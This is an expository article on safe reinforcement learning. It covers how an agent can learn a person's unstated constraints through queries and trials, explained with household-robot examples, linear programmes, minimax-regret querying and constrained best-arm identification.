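# Learning a safe optimal policy from few human constraint queries and few risky trials

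## What must be learned, and what does learning it cost?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or robot that chooses actions) improves by trial and error, guided by a reward, which is a number that measures how well it does its task. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on how the agent may earn that reward. Often a designer can write these limits down in advance, such as a motor's maximum torque or a drone's permitted altitude. The problem is harder when the limits exist only in a person's judgement. The reward then specifies the task but not which ways of doing it the person would find unacceptable, so the agent has to find out by asking, watching, or trying something and waiting for a reaction.

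Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, illustrate the problem with a simulated household robot. Its owner wants it to turn off a switch as quickly as is safely possible. The quickest route crosses a carpet and dirties it. Two slower routes involve pushing a box aside and opening a door. An even slower route goes around the boxes but also needs the door open. The robot can predict all of these effects, but not which of them the owner minds. A box might hold something fragile, and an open door might let the cat out. The owner may not have the time or foresight to list every such thing, and may assume that the robot has common sense.

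A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each situation. A policy is safe if it satisfies every constraint the person holds, stated or not, and the safe optimal policy is the safe policy with the highest reward. For the robot, that could be any of the four routes, depending on what the owner thinks about carpets, boxes and doors.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probability of reaching each next state after taking an action, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π assigns probabilities to the actions available in each state, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected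 total reward.

The constrained version adds a cost c(s, a) for behaviour that someone wants to limit, and a ceiling d on its expected total. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the usual form:

maximise over π: E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to: E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here E is the average over the runs that π would produce, and the sums are over the time steps t of a run. If there are several kinds of harm, each has its own cost and ceiling. If the problem is small and the model and costs are known, a linear programme solves the problem exactly.

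A limit on average cost allows the agent to sometimes do what a hard rule would forbid. Suppose that crossing the carpet has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, the detour has a reward of 6 and no cost, the limit d is 0.25, and there is no discounting. The best policy then crosses the carpet in a quarter of its runs, for an average reward of 7. An owner who meant "keep off the carpet" wanted the agent to always take the detour, for a reward of 6. Zhang and colleagues therefore write their constraint as a hard rule. In their linear programme, x(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s, and they set x(s, a) = 0 for every state in which the agent has changed something it has no permission to change. The general formula gives the same result if costs are never negative and d is zero, because non-negative numbers average to zero only when they are all zero.

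*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing a safety constraint. Three require the constraint to hold with probability one, and the others bound an average or a probability. The strict versions usually give more safety and less reward. An older operations-research paper, *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, makes the same comparison for long-run average costs. The two kinds of constraint are equivalent for some classes of problem, but for many others they allow different policies and lead to different optimal ones.

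One could also include the person's objections in the reward by subtracting a penalty λc(s, a) at each step. Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as setting how heavily a violation counts, and under suitable conditions the right λ recovers the constrained optimum. But the right λ depends on the task, as Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022) show with a driving simulation in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*. With a penalty that suits ordinary driving, a car that should pull over to the roadside fails to do so because the penalty for leaving the lane is too strong. When three vehicles block the road, the same controller tries to drive through them to keep its speed. A controller with the same preferences written as constraints pulls over in the first scene and stops in the second. Lindner (2023), in *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement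 Learning from Human Feedback*, argues more generally that some human preferences behave like constraints, such as wanting to arrive quickly while driving safely, without trading one against the other.

### Why trials alone may teach nothing

In the standard constrained problem, as Kushwaha and colleagues present it, the environment returns a cost after each action, just as it returns a reward. This is reasonable for a collision or an overloaded motor, where the damage is observable. But when a robot pushes a box and it slides across the floor as expected, the robot observes exactly the same thing whether or not the owner minds. No learning algorithm can discover the owner's preference from repeated trials unless someone objects or approves. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues treat asking the user as the only way to find out. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) has a similar case,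 in which an agent pushes a box over a rug and dirties it, unaware that this carries any penalty.

Monitored Markov decision processes, a recent variant of the framework, make this gap explicit by separating what happens from what the agent sees. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the environment always produces a reward, but a "monitor" may hide it. For example, if the monitor is a human supervisor who leaves the room, the task stays the same but the agent sees no reward. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) distinguishes this from sparse rewards, where informative rewards are rare but always visible. Persistence eventually turns up a rare reward but doesn't reveal a hidden one, so the agent may need to take a separate action, such as asking or switching the monitoring on, which can carry its own penalty.

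Both papers are about hidden rewards, but the argument also applies to hidden costs. It also means that a lack of objection is weak evidence that an action is allowed, because the owner may be out of the house. Where the agent can never see the result of an action, the 2025 paper has it assume the worst and take an alternative whose result it can see. Zhang and colleagues have their robot treat every change as forbidden until it learns that the change is allowed. This caution reduces the reward and sometimes leaves no permitted way to do the task.

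### Queries, exploratory trials and violations

Learning the constraints uses up three things.

- A query is one request to a person for information about the constraints.
- An exploratory trial is one run of a policy or action in the environment, made in order to learn.
- A violation is an exploratory trial, or a step of one, that breaks a constraint.

Queries, trials and violations can occur separately. If the robot asks about the carpet before it moves, that is a query without a trial. An hour of practising turns on a bare floor involves many trials but no queries or violations. If the robot crosses the carpet while the owner is away, that is a trial and perhaps a violation, and the robot learns nothing about her wishes. In other problems, a single event counts as more than one of these. Lindner and colleagues describe a manufacturer looking for the lowest-calorie cookie that at least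 95% of customers like. The manufacturer can calculate the calories from the recipe but needs a tasting to find out whether people like the cookie, so every trial recipe is also a request for human judgement.

In published results, "sample complexity", the number of samples a method needs to reach a given accuracy with a given probability, may refer to any of these counts. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) gives separate bounds for runs in the environment and for requests to the person who labels actions.

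The number of queries is only a rough measure of human effort. Zhang and colleagues allow their robot to interrupt the user once, but its question can cover up to k features of the house, so the user may have to make up to k decisions. Someone who watches a whole run to give one verdict may also take longer than someone who answers ten short questions.

### Three settings

How the three counts should weigh against each other depends on what the agent already knows and on where it makes its mistakes.

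In some problems the agent can predict the effects of its actions and has to learn only the constraints. The household robot, for example, has a complete model of the building, so it can plan every route without trials and needs only queries. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the case where every route to the switch changes something the robot has no permission to change. The robot asks questions such as "Can I move box b1 away?" until it either has a safe policy or has shown that none exists, and it aims to ask as few questions as possible on average.

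In other problems, violations are tolerable while the agent learns but not afterwards. Lindner and colleagues consider a car manufacturer choosing among controllers. Travel time is easy to compute, but drivers and passengers must judge whether a ride feels safe and comfortable. The candidates run in a simulator, so a dangerous one harms nobody, and only the controller the method finally recommends has to satisfy the constraints. The manufacturer wants to minimize the number of trials that need human feedback. The number of violations hardly matters, provided the simulator is realistic enough for people's judgments to hold on the road.

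In other problems, violations are never tolerable. Bennett and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that must not roll off a staircase, run over electrical cords or vacuum up its owner's possessions, even while training. To guarantee this, they assume that the robot starts with a safe policy, which may be as simple as not moving, and that the true boundary between safe and unsafe actions is among the candidates the agent considers. These are strong assumptions, but without something like them there would be no guarantee that the robot's first action is safe.

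Wachi and colleagues divide existing algorithms in much the same way, into those that guarantee safety only after learning has converged and those that also guarantee it during training. A method designed for training in a simulator may need very little human time and still be useless for training in a real house, where a robot could fall down the stairs before it learns to avoid them.

### Forms and timing of human input

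People can convey a constraint in several forms.

| Form | What the person supplies | In the household |
|---|---|---|
| Answer about a feature | Whether the agent may change one aspect of the world | The door may be opened, the boxes must stay |
| Yes/no label | A verdict on one action in one situation, or on a whole run | Driving forward here, next to the cable: unsafe |
| Demonstration | A recorded run that respects the constraints | The owner steers the robot to the switch herself |
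| Comparison | Which of two runs is more acceptable | The detour rather than the carpet |
| Correction | A change to what the agent did or is about to do | The owner turns the robot away from the carpet |
| Written rule | A statement that covers many situations | Never touch anything on the desk |

Other lists divide the field slightly differently. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) works with six types that include numerical ratings, and *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates feedback on particular instances of behaviour from feedback on features. The latter distinction has a large effect on how much feedback a robot needs, because "the carpet is off limits" applies to every route across the carpet, including routes the robot has not yet planned, whereas a label on one action may settle only that action. Demonstrations can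 also be ambiguous, since an owner who walks around the carpet may be protecting it or may simply prefer that way.

The value of information about constraints depends on when the person gives it. Before the first trial, it can prevent every violation it covers, but the person has to judge from a description. Between runs, the agent can ask about situations it has met. Bennett and colleagues restrict their robot to these questions because nobody can list in advance everything that will appear on its camera. During a run, a person can block or replace an action, which prevents harm if they react in time but requires their attention for as long as the robot is moving. After a run, the person knows exactly what happened, but their verdict can only prevent the same violation from happening again.

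The timing of an intervention may also be informative, though not always about the constraint. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by the same group in which people intervened sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot appeared more competent.

### A speed dial with one unknown limit

A small example shows how much form and timing can change the number of queries and risky trials needed. A robot has a speed dial with settings 1 to 1,023, plus an off position that is always acceptable. Faster is better for the task. The owner accepts every setting up to some limit and none above it. The limit may be anywhere from 0 (off) to 1,023, so there are 1,024 possibilities.

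Suppose first that she can judge a description. The robot asks whether 512 would be acceptable. If she says yes, the limit is between 512 and 1,023; if not, it is between 0 and 511. Either way 512 possibilities remain, and each further question halves them. The robot can therefore find the limit with ten questions, without any trials or violations. Nine questions would not always be enough, because nine yes/no answers can distinguish at most 512 cases.

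Now suppose she can't judge a speed setting until she has seen the robot move at that speed. The search is the same, but each question now requires a trial, so the robot needs ten trials, and every trial she judges "too fast" is a violation. If all the limits are equally likely, the expected number of violations is five. If she accepts no movement at all, the robot tries 512, 256, 128 and so on down to 1, and all ten trials are violations. Other search orders use more trials to reduce the number of violations.

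The robot may need more or fewer than ten questions. If the owner can name her limit, one is enough. If her tolerance did not follow the order of the speeds, so that she might dislike 300 and accept 400, the robot could need a question for every setting. Bennett and colleagues also distinguish yes/no labels from numerical ones. If the robot knows only that 200 is acceptable and 700 is not, it still doesn't know which of the 499 settings between them are acceptable. If the owner could instead give an exact score that fell linearly with speed and reached zero at her limit, two scores at different speeds would locate the limit.

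In a simulator, ten violations may be acceptable if they yield ten useful judgments. But in a house where no violation is tolerable, a robot whose owner can judge only what she has seen has nothing it can safely try. Any speed above zero might be too fast, so the robot must stay off unless some other source of information shows that a first step is safe.

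## What can be settled by asking before the first trial?

If the owner can judge an effect from a description, the robot can find a safe first step by asking. To describe the effect correctly, the robot must know in advance what each action changes. Zhang and colleagues give methods for this case in two papers. The 2018 method improves a safe policy that the robot already has, and the 2020 method looks for a safe policy when the robot has none. Neither method causes a violation as long as the robot's model and the owner's answers are correct.

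### Free, locked and unknown features

Both papers describe the world as a list of features, such as the robot's position, the cleanliness of a carpet or whether a door is open. Features the robot knows it may change are free. These include its own position and the switch, since turning the switch off is the task. Features the robot knows it must not change are locked, like a vase the owner has warned it about. All other features are unknown. For the owner, every feature is either free or locked, and the papers assume that the robot's initial list of free and locked features agrees with hers.

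An unknown feature counts as locked until the owner says that it is free. Under this rule a linear programme gives the best known-safe policy. As before, x(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the robot takes action a in state s:

maximise over x ≥ 0: Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to: Σₐ x(s′, a) = start(s′) + γ Σ x(s, a) T(s′ | s, a) for every state s′

and: x(s, a) = 0 in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value

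Here T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and start(s′) is 1 for the robot's starting state and 0 for all others. The first condition ensures that the robot is in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. To turn the solution into a policy, the robot divides x(s, a) by the sum of x over all actions in s, which gives the probability of taking action a in that state.

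The second condition is strict. The robot may not open an unknown door, even if it would close the door a moment later, because the state with the door open is off limits. It also may not take an action with a one-in-a-million chance of knocking over a locked vase.

A robot that stands still changes nothing, so it meets this condition without doing its job. The 2020 paper therefore also requires the robot to spend a minimum expected discounted time in goal states, such as those where the switch is off. In the house, the carpet, boxes and doors are all unknown, so the programme has no solution with this requirement and the robot has to ask.

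### Which questions can matter

Zhang and colleagues think having the robot ask about every unknown feature would be too tedious for the owner, so they first discard the questions whose answers could never affect the plan. A policy is dominating if it is best for at least one way of splitting the unknown features into free and locked. Its relevant features are the unknown features it changes.

In the house, the four routes to the switch are the dominating policies. The robot crosses the carpet if the carpet is free. Otherwise it opens door 2 and, in order of preference, moves box 1, moves box 2 or walks around them both. The relevant features are therefore the carpet, boxes 1 and 2, and door 2. The house also has a third box and a third door, but the robot never needs to ask about them because the best route never changes either one, whatever the owner thinks of the other features.

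Finding the best policy for every split would mean solving the linear programme 2ⁿ times for n unknown features. The 2018 algorithm instead builds the list of relevant features as it goes. It starts with nothing locked, finds the carpet route and adds the carpet to the list. It then locks the carpet, finds the next route and adds box 1 and door 2. It stops when it has no new features to add and has dealt with every combination of those on the list.

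The algorithm skips planning for 11 of the 16 combinations of the four relevant features. The carpet route is best whenever the carpet is free, so one plan also covers seven further combinations. When the carpet is locked, the next-best route uses box 1, so locking box 2 as well makes no difference, and that combination can be skipped too. When the carpet and door 2 are both locked, no route exists, and locking boxes as well cannot create one, so the last three need no planning.

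The algorithm still finds every dominating policy. Suppose we lock some features on the final list and some off it. The algorithm has already found a policy that is best when only the first group is locked. That policy doesn't change any features off the list, because any feature it changed would be on the list. So it is still the best policy when the second group is locked too.

### Finding any safe policy

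In the 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues also give the robot a probability, for each unknown feature, that the owner considers it free. The robot asks about one feature at a time.

Their small example has two routes to a switch. The upper route changes features 1 and 2, and the lower route changes features 1 and 3. Neither route changes the fourth unknown feature, so it is irrelevant. Feature 1 is free with probability 0.5, and features 2 and 3 are each free with probability 0.6.

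Finding a safe policy and proving that none exists are both set-cover problems. In these problems, we choose items so that every set in a collection contains at least one of them. No safe policy exists if every route contains a locked feature. Here the routes are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, so the robot can stop if feature 1 is locked, or if features 2 and 3 both are.

The condition for success uses irreducible infeasible sets, a concept from linear programming. In this problem, such a set is a group of unknown features for which no safe policy exists if all of them are locked and everything else is free, but freeing any one of them makes a safe policy possible again. The example has two such sets, {1} and {2, 3}. A safe policy exists exactly when every such set contains a free feature.

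A safe policy exists when every feature on some route is free, but this fact does not help the robot choose a question. The infeasible sets do, because they show that feature 1 can block both routes by itself, while features 2 and 3 can block them only together.

After each answer, the robot updates both collections. If the feature is free, the robot removes every infeasible set that contains it and deletes the feature from the routes. If the feature is locked, the robot removes every route that contains it and deletes the feature from the infeasible sets. When either collection is empty, the robot has its result.

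An exact search for the best order of questions takes time that grows as 3ⁿ with the number n of relevant features. Zhang and colleagues use a greedy rule instead, which looks only one question ahead. If p is the probability that a feature is free, its score is

p × (share of the remaining infeasible sets that contain it) + (1 − p) × (share of the remaining routes that contain it)

The robot asks about the feature with the highest score, which here is feature 1. Feature 1 is in one of the two infeasible sets and in both routes, so it scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75. Features 2 and 3 are each in one infeasible set and one route, so each scores 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5.

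With probability 0.5 the owner says that feature 1 is locked, and the robot stops after one question because both routes need it. Otherwise it asks about feature 2. If that is free, which has probability 0.6, the upper route is safe and the robot has asked two questions. If not, it needs a third question, about feature 3. The average is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7 questions

A more obvious rule is to pursue the route most likely to be safe, starting with the feature on it most likely to be free. Both routes have a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so suppose that the robot picks the upper one. It asks about feature 2 first. If that is free, a question about feature 1 settles the matter, for a total of two. If feature 2 is locked, the robot turns to the lower route and asks about feature 3. A locked feature 3 ends the search after two questions, while a free one makes a third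 question necessary, about feature 1. The average is

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2) = 2.24 questions

The second rule does worse because it puts off the question that could rule out both routes at once.

The greedy rule can also choose a poor first question. If feature 1 is free with probability 0.9 and the other two with probability 0.1 each, there is probably no safe route, and the quickest way to show this is to ask about features 2 and 3. The greedy rule still starts with feature 1 and takes 2.71 questions on average. A second rule in the same paper estimates how many questions would remain after each possible answer and weights these estimates by the probabilities of the answers. It starts with feature 2 and takes 2.09 questions on average.

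In both set-cover problems, asking about a feature later never covers more sets than asking about it now. Golovin and Krause showed in 2011 that greedy choice is close to optimal for problems with this property. Their guarantee would apply if the robot knew in advance whether a safe policy existed, but the robot is asking questions to find that out. Zhang and colleagues have no bound for the combined rule and rely on experiments.

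The experiments use a simulated 6 × 6 grid with five random walls and 10, 12 or 14 carpets, and the owner may or may not mind the robot dirtying each carpet. Across 200 random layouts per setting, both rules asked close to the optimal number of questions. The second rule came closer but took slightly more computation. With 14 carpets, finding the optimal question took about 41 seconds each time. The likeliest-route rule and the other simple rules generally asked more questions, although some did well when nearly all carpets were likely to be free or nearly all likely to be locked. The results were similar on a 10 × 10 grid with 40 carpets, where the robot listed routes and infeasible sets for five seconds and then used the incomplete list.

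An incomplete list of infeasible sets can be dangerous if the robot also uses it to decide when to stop. The paper's shortcut for computing these sets can miss some even on small problems, because it accepts only sets that share exactly one feature with each route. For example, suppose three routes change features {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. Locking features 1 and 2 blocks all three routes, and freeing either feature opens one, so {1, 2} fits the definition of an infeasible set. But it shares two features with the first route, so the shortcut rejects it. The shortcut finds no infeasible sets in this example, and the robot would take that as proof that a safe policy exists before it had asked anything. Solving the linear programme again after every answer, as the robot does on the larger grid, avoids this error.

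### Improving a safe policy with one question

Once the robot has a safe policy, more questions can only raise its reward. In the 2018 paper, the robot can ask one question about up to k features. It has no probabilities for the answers, so it cannot choose the question with the best average result. Instead, it chooses the question with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice it is compared with.

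Let Q be the set of features in the question and C the set of features that are really free. The robot can use only the permissions it has asked about, which are the features in both sets. Write u(Q, C) for the reward of the best policy it can then follow. The largest regret of Q is

MR(Q) = max over Q′ and C of [ u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C) ]

where Q′ is any other question about k features. The minimax-regret question is the Q with the smallest MR(Q).

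For example, suppose the house has one more route, which is slow but known to be safe, worth 2. Crossing the carpet is worth 10, moving box 1 and opening door 2 is worth 8, moving box 2 and opening door 2 is worth 7, and opening only door 2 is worth 5. The robot may ask about two features.

| Question | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door 2 | Box 1 and door 2 are free: the robot gets 5, but could have had 8 | 3 |
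| Carpet and either box | Box 1 and door 2 are free: the robot gets 2, but could have had 8 | 6 |
| Any pair without the carpet | The carpet is free: the robot gets 2, but could have had 10 | 8 |

Of the two-feature questions, the robot should ask the one about the carpet and door 2. A longer question might have revealed more, but it isn't part of this comparison.

Trying every Q′ and every C would take too long. But the worst case always corresponds to one dominating policy that changes at most k unknown features, so the robot only has to check those policies:

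MR(Q) = max over such policies π′ of [ V(π′) − V(best policy given permission for the features in Q that π′ changes) ]

V is a policy's expected total reward. Two further theorems let the algorithm discard questions without evaluating them. In one of the paper's layouts, the algorithm needs to consider only three carpets however many there are, but in another it still has to evaluate every pair.

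Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 random 6 × 6 grids with ten carpets and a path along the edge that was always safe. It found a minimax-regret question every time and took less computation than an exhaustive search. A greedy method from work on recommender systems often did as well when k was small, but fell behind as k grew. The gap was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features. When k was close to the number of unknown features, almost any question was good. The test scored the questions against simulated owners, so it does not show how well people answer four questions at once.

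The criterion came from work on rewards. Regan and Boutilier's *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) considered a user who finds it hard to put exact numbers on rewards. Their program asks yes/no questions, such as whether the reward for an action in a state is at least a given number, and concentrates on the rewards that affect its current worst case. In a simulated problem of sharing computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action, it asked about 12% of them on average. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions. Much about the rewards was still uncertain, but that uncertainty no longer affected the choice of policy.

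### Planning without asking

An agent can also do without questions and choose the policy with the best worst case. This is called maxmin planning. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, apply it to an agent that does not know its reward exactly. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, with unknown weights w. The agent has a set W of weights that fit what it knows, for example from an expert whose behaviour is within ε of optimal. If μ(π) is the expected discounted total of each feature under policy π, the agent solves

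max over π of min over w in W of w · μ(π)

In their example, a top route is worth 100 under one set of weights and 70 under another, while a bottom route is worth 90 under both. An expert takes the top route, but the agent takes the bottom one because its worst case is 90, compared with 70 for the top route.

Huang and colleagues prove that an exact solution takes polynomial time if the agent can solve ordinary Markov decision processes in polynomial time. They also give a simpler iterative method whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds. In a simulated test, the expert moved through a 10 × 10 grid with four types of terrain. The agent then had to cross a 50 × 50 grid that included a fifth type, which the expert had never encountered. The maxmin agent avoided the new terrain completely.

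This resembles the rule that unknown counts as locked, but it is weaker. The weights lie between −1 and 1, so crossing the new terrain carries a limited penalty even in the worst case, and the agent would cross if every other path were bad enough. The agent can also be too cautious. In a second test, it balanced a pole on a moving cart with an unfamiliar block on either side. With one expert's behaviour to learn from, it kept away from both blocks, although the yellow one was harmless. When it also had data from a second expert, who had worked near the yellow block, it moved freely past that block.

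Regan and Boutilier explain why maxmin planning tends to be more conservative than minimax regret. Suppose policy A is worth 100 under one possible reward and 4 under another, while policy B is worth 10 and 5. Maxmin planning picks B, because its worst case is 5 rather than 4. Minimax regret picks A, because A is at most 1 worse than B, while B can be 90 worse than A. The choice between them also affects what an agent asks. In the server problem, questions guided by maxmin planning covered 68% of the state-action pairs, compared with 12% for minimax regret. For an agent that can't ask questions, though, maxmin planning at least guarantees a minimum reward, provided the true weights are in W.

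### Where the assumptions give way

Computation is the most obvious limit. Pruning helps when few features are relevant, but in the worst case the number of policies to compute still doubles with each relevant feature. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, ran the 2018 method on five kinds of grid task with all features unknown and k = 2. It solved no instance within 30 minutes, which they attribute to the exponential number of dominating policies. Zhang and colleagues point out that approximations are safe to use at this stage, since they only affect which question the robot asks. A poor approximation may waste the owner's time, but the policy the robot finally carries out still comes from the linear programme with every remaining unknown feature locked.

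Both papers also assume that the answer about one feature reveals nothing about any other. But an owner who lets the robot move one box may well let it move them all. If the robot knows that the boxes go together, one question can replace several. Correlation also weakens the argument for ignoring irrelevant features, because asking about box 3 might help the robot learn about box 1. Permissions can also depend on circumstances. The owner may allow an open interior door only while the front door is shut, or only if the robot closes it before it finishes. Each such condition adds possible questions and can increase the number of policies to compute.

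The safety guarantee also depends on correct answers. If the human mistakenly answers "yes", the robot can break a constraint, and neither method would detect the mistake. A mistaken "no" only reduces the reward somewhat.

The list of features may be incomplete too. A robot with no feature for scratches on the floor cannot lock them or ask about them. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies a robot whose model leaves out side effects. The robot asks a person about its actions in selected situations and uses the answers to train a classifier that predicts whether an action causes no harm, mild harm or severe harm. It can ask for approval, a correction, a ranking of two actions or a demonstration, and it considers how much effort each format takes and how likely the person is to reply. It concentrates its questions on the kinds of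 situation where earlier answers showed its predictions were wrong.

This robot treats every action as harmless until someone objects, the opposite of the assumption in Zhang and colleagues. It also penalizes harm instead of ruling it out, so its safety depends on its classifier and the chosen penalties. In four simulated tasks, it caused about as little harm as the best of the other querying methods, or less. In three of the tasks, its average cost of reaching the goal was higher than that of a robot that ignored side effects. With breakable vases in the way, for example, its average cost was 63.0, compared with 36.0 for that robot and 54.5 for one that knew every penalty in advance. In the fourth task, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, it had the lowest cost of all, including the robot that knew every penalty. Corrections reduced harm with the fewest answers but need constant supervision,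 while approvals took more answers. The feedback was simulated or came from recorded game play, and Anand and Saisubramanian assume that every answer is immediate and accurate, so the burden on real people remains untested.

Even with a good list of features, the owner may misunderstand what the robot's actions do. Mechergui and Sreedharan give the example of a supervisor who has mixed up two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. Any reward that she thinks is right will send the robot to the wrong state. Her confusion would also affect her answer to a question about the switch ("May I press the left one?"), but not to a question about the result ("Must I avoid this state?"), because she is wrong only about which switch leads there.

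Their method asks about results. It assumes that the robot knows how the person pictures the task and that she chose a reward whose best policies, in that picture, do what she wants. Every state those policies visit must then be acceptable to her, so the robot knows that some states are allowed before it asks anything. It treats the states they never visit as possibly forbidden, looks for a plan that avoids them, and asks only about those that get in the way. In the tests, it needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the task and the size of the grid, with the highest average on an 11 × 11 grid. Computation took less than four minutes. A simulated person answered every question correctly, and the robot had an exact copy of that person's picture of the task, which would be hard to obtain from a real owner.

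The robot cannot correct an error in its model by asking questions. If the owner says that it may push box 1, and the box rolls into a lamp that the model did not place in its path, the robot has changed something it had no permission to change. The owner answered correctly, but the robot's question described the wrong effect. The robot has to try a push to find out whether it does what the model predicts.

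## Which options need testing if only the best safe one is wanted?

Some options can only be judged by trying them, but the agent doesn't have to try them all. Suppose a manufacturer has ten controllers for a car and wants the fastest one that a passenger finds acceptable. It knows how fast each controller is, but the passenger has to ride in the car to judge whether the ride is comfortable. The manufacturer tests the controllers from the fastest down. If the passenger rejects the first two and accepts the third, the manufacturer can stop, because the other seven are slower.

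Passengers usually disagree and change their minds, so a controller near the limit of what they accept needs many rides. Controllers that behave alike also tend to get similar verdicts, so a ride in one is evidence about the others. The search above accounts for neither, but Lindner and colleagues study a harder version that includes both, which they call constrained linear best-arm identification. An "arm" is one of the available options, a term that comes from slot machines.

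### A known reward and an unknown limit

Each option x is a list of d numbers, its features. For a controller, these could measure how often it leaves its lane and how close it gets to other cars. Its reward is θᵀx, the sum of the features multiplied by known weights θ. Its constraint value is φᵀx, a sum of the same features with unknown weights φ, and the option is safe if this value is no higher than a limit τ. The task is to solve

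maximise over the available options x: θᵀx

subject to: φᵀx ≤ τ

Testing an option means trying it and observing its constraint value plus random noise, which represents the variation in people's judgements. As in the cookie example, every test is both an exploratory trial and a query. All options share the same weights φ, so testing one also provides information about others with similar features. If the limit is also unknown, we can add a feature that has the same value for every option, and its weight accounts for the limit.

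The aim is to find the best safe option with probability at least 1 − δ, using as few tests as possible. The tests happen in a simulator, so only the final recommendation has to be safe.

### What makes a case hard

Before it can stop, the agent has to rule out every plausible φ that would change its recommendation. This could happen in two ways. The option it is about to recommend could be unsafe, or an option with a higher reward could be safe. Lindner and colleagues use these two possibilities to prove a lower bound on the expected number of tests N:

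E[N] ≥ 2 ln(1/(2.4δ)) × max over x in B of [ xᵀA⁻¹x / (φᵀx − τ)² ]

B contains the best safe option and every option with at least as much reward. A is the sum of λ(x)xxᵀ over all options, where λ(x) is the share of tests spent on x. The numerator measures how uncertain the value of x remains when the agent spreads its tests this way. The denominator is the squared distance of x from the limit. The formula assumes a noise variance of 1. Strictly, it gives the number of tests needed to tell the true case from the most similar one with a different answer.

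If δ is 0.05, the first factor is about 4.24. Suppose only one option is in doubt, it lies 0.1 from the limit, and the agent uses all its tests on it. The numerator is 1, and the bound is 424 tests. At a distance of 0.05, the bound is about 1,700. If B instead contains ten options, all 0.1 from the limit, and testing one gives no information about the others, the agent has to divide its tests among them. This raises the numerator to 10 and the bound to 4,240.

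A case is therefore hard if it has many dimensions or if options lie close to the limit. Lindner and colleagues show that, leaving out the first factor, the best possible allocation does no worse than d/C², where d is the number of dimensions and C is the distance from the limit to the nearest option. Options with less reward than the best safe one do not appear in the lower bound, however close to the limit they are, but the agent doesn't know at the start which options these are.

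### Adaptive Constraint Learning

Lindner and colleagues' algorithm, Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL), finds this out as it goes. It works in rounds. At the end of each round, it estimates φ from the test results by least squares and calculates a confidence interval for every option's constraint value. It then sorts the options, as in this example with a limit of 0:

| Controller | Reward | Interval for constraint value | Status |
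|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.2 to 0.6 | Unsafe |
| B | 8 | −0.1 to 0.3 | Undecided |
| C | 7 | −0.4 to −0.1 | Safe |
| D | 6 | −0.2 to 0.2 | Dropped, because C is safe and better |
| E | 3 | −0.3 to 0.1 | Dropped, because C is safe and better |

Only B still needs testing. D and E could be on either side of the limit, but that no longer affects the recommendation. The algorithm recommends B if it is safe and C otherwise.

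For the next round, ACOL chooses the mix of tests that minimizes the largest uncertainty about any undecided option. Each round is long enough to halve the maximum allowed width of the intervals, which takes roughly four times as many tests if the undecided options stay the same. ACOL stops when no option is undecided and recommends the highest-reward option it has shown to be safe. If the option nearest the limit is 0.01 away, seven rounds are enough.

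A simpler method called G-allocation chooses tests to reduce the uncertainty about every option equally. It matches the worst-case bound of d/C², up to logarithmic factors, but it would keep investigating D and E. ACOL has the same worst-case guarantee and a better one in easier cases. It doesn't reach the lower bound for every individual case, because some of its early tests go to options that turn out to be irrelevant.

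ACOL also discards its earlier data at the start of each round, because its confidence intervals are valid only if the choice of tests does not depend on the results in the same data. A greedy variant, G-ACOL, keeps all its data, always tests the undecided option with the most uncertain value, and can stop after any test. Its intervals must account for the influence of earlier results on later choices, which makes them wider by a factor of about √d and weakens the guarantee.

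### How many judgements it takes

In one set of simulated problems, Lindner and colleagues added features that had nothing to do with the limit. One option was just within the limit, one was just over it, and all the others were clearly safe but had no reward. G-allocation and uniform testing needed more tests as the number of irrelevant features grew. ACOL did not, because it soon focused on the two options near the limit. These problems are nearly ideal for ACOL, since it can drop almost every option early.

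In the driving simulator, a more realistic test, the options were precomputed controllers and a simulated passenger gave yes/no judgements. Each judgement was random, with a probability that depended linearly on the controller's constraint value. ACOL needed about 100,000 judgements, fewer than any other method with a guarantee. G-ACOL, which uses narrower intervals that the researchers tuned by hand, needed only about 1,000 but doesn't guarantee a correct answer. At one minute per judgement, ACOL would take about 1,670 hours and G-ACOL about 17.

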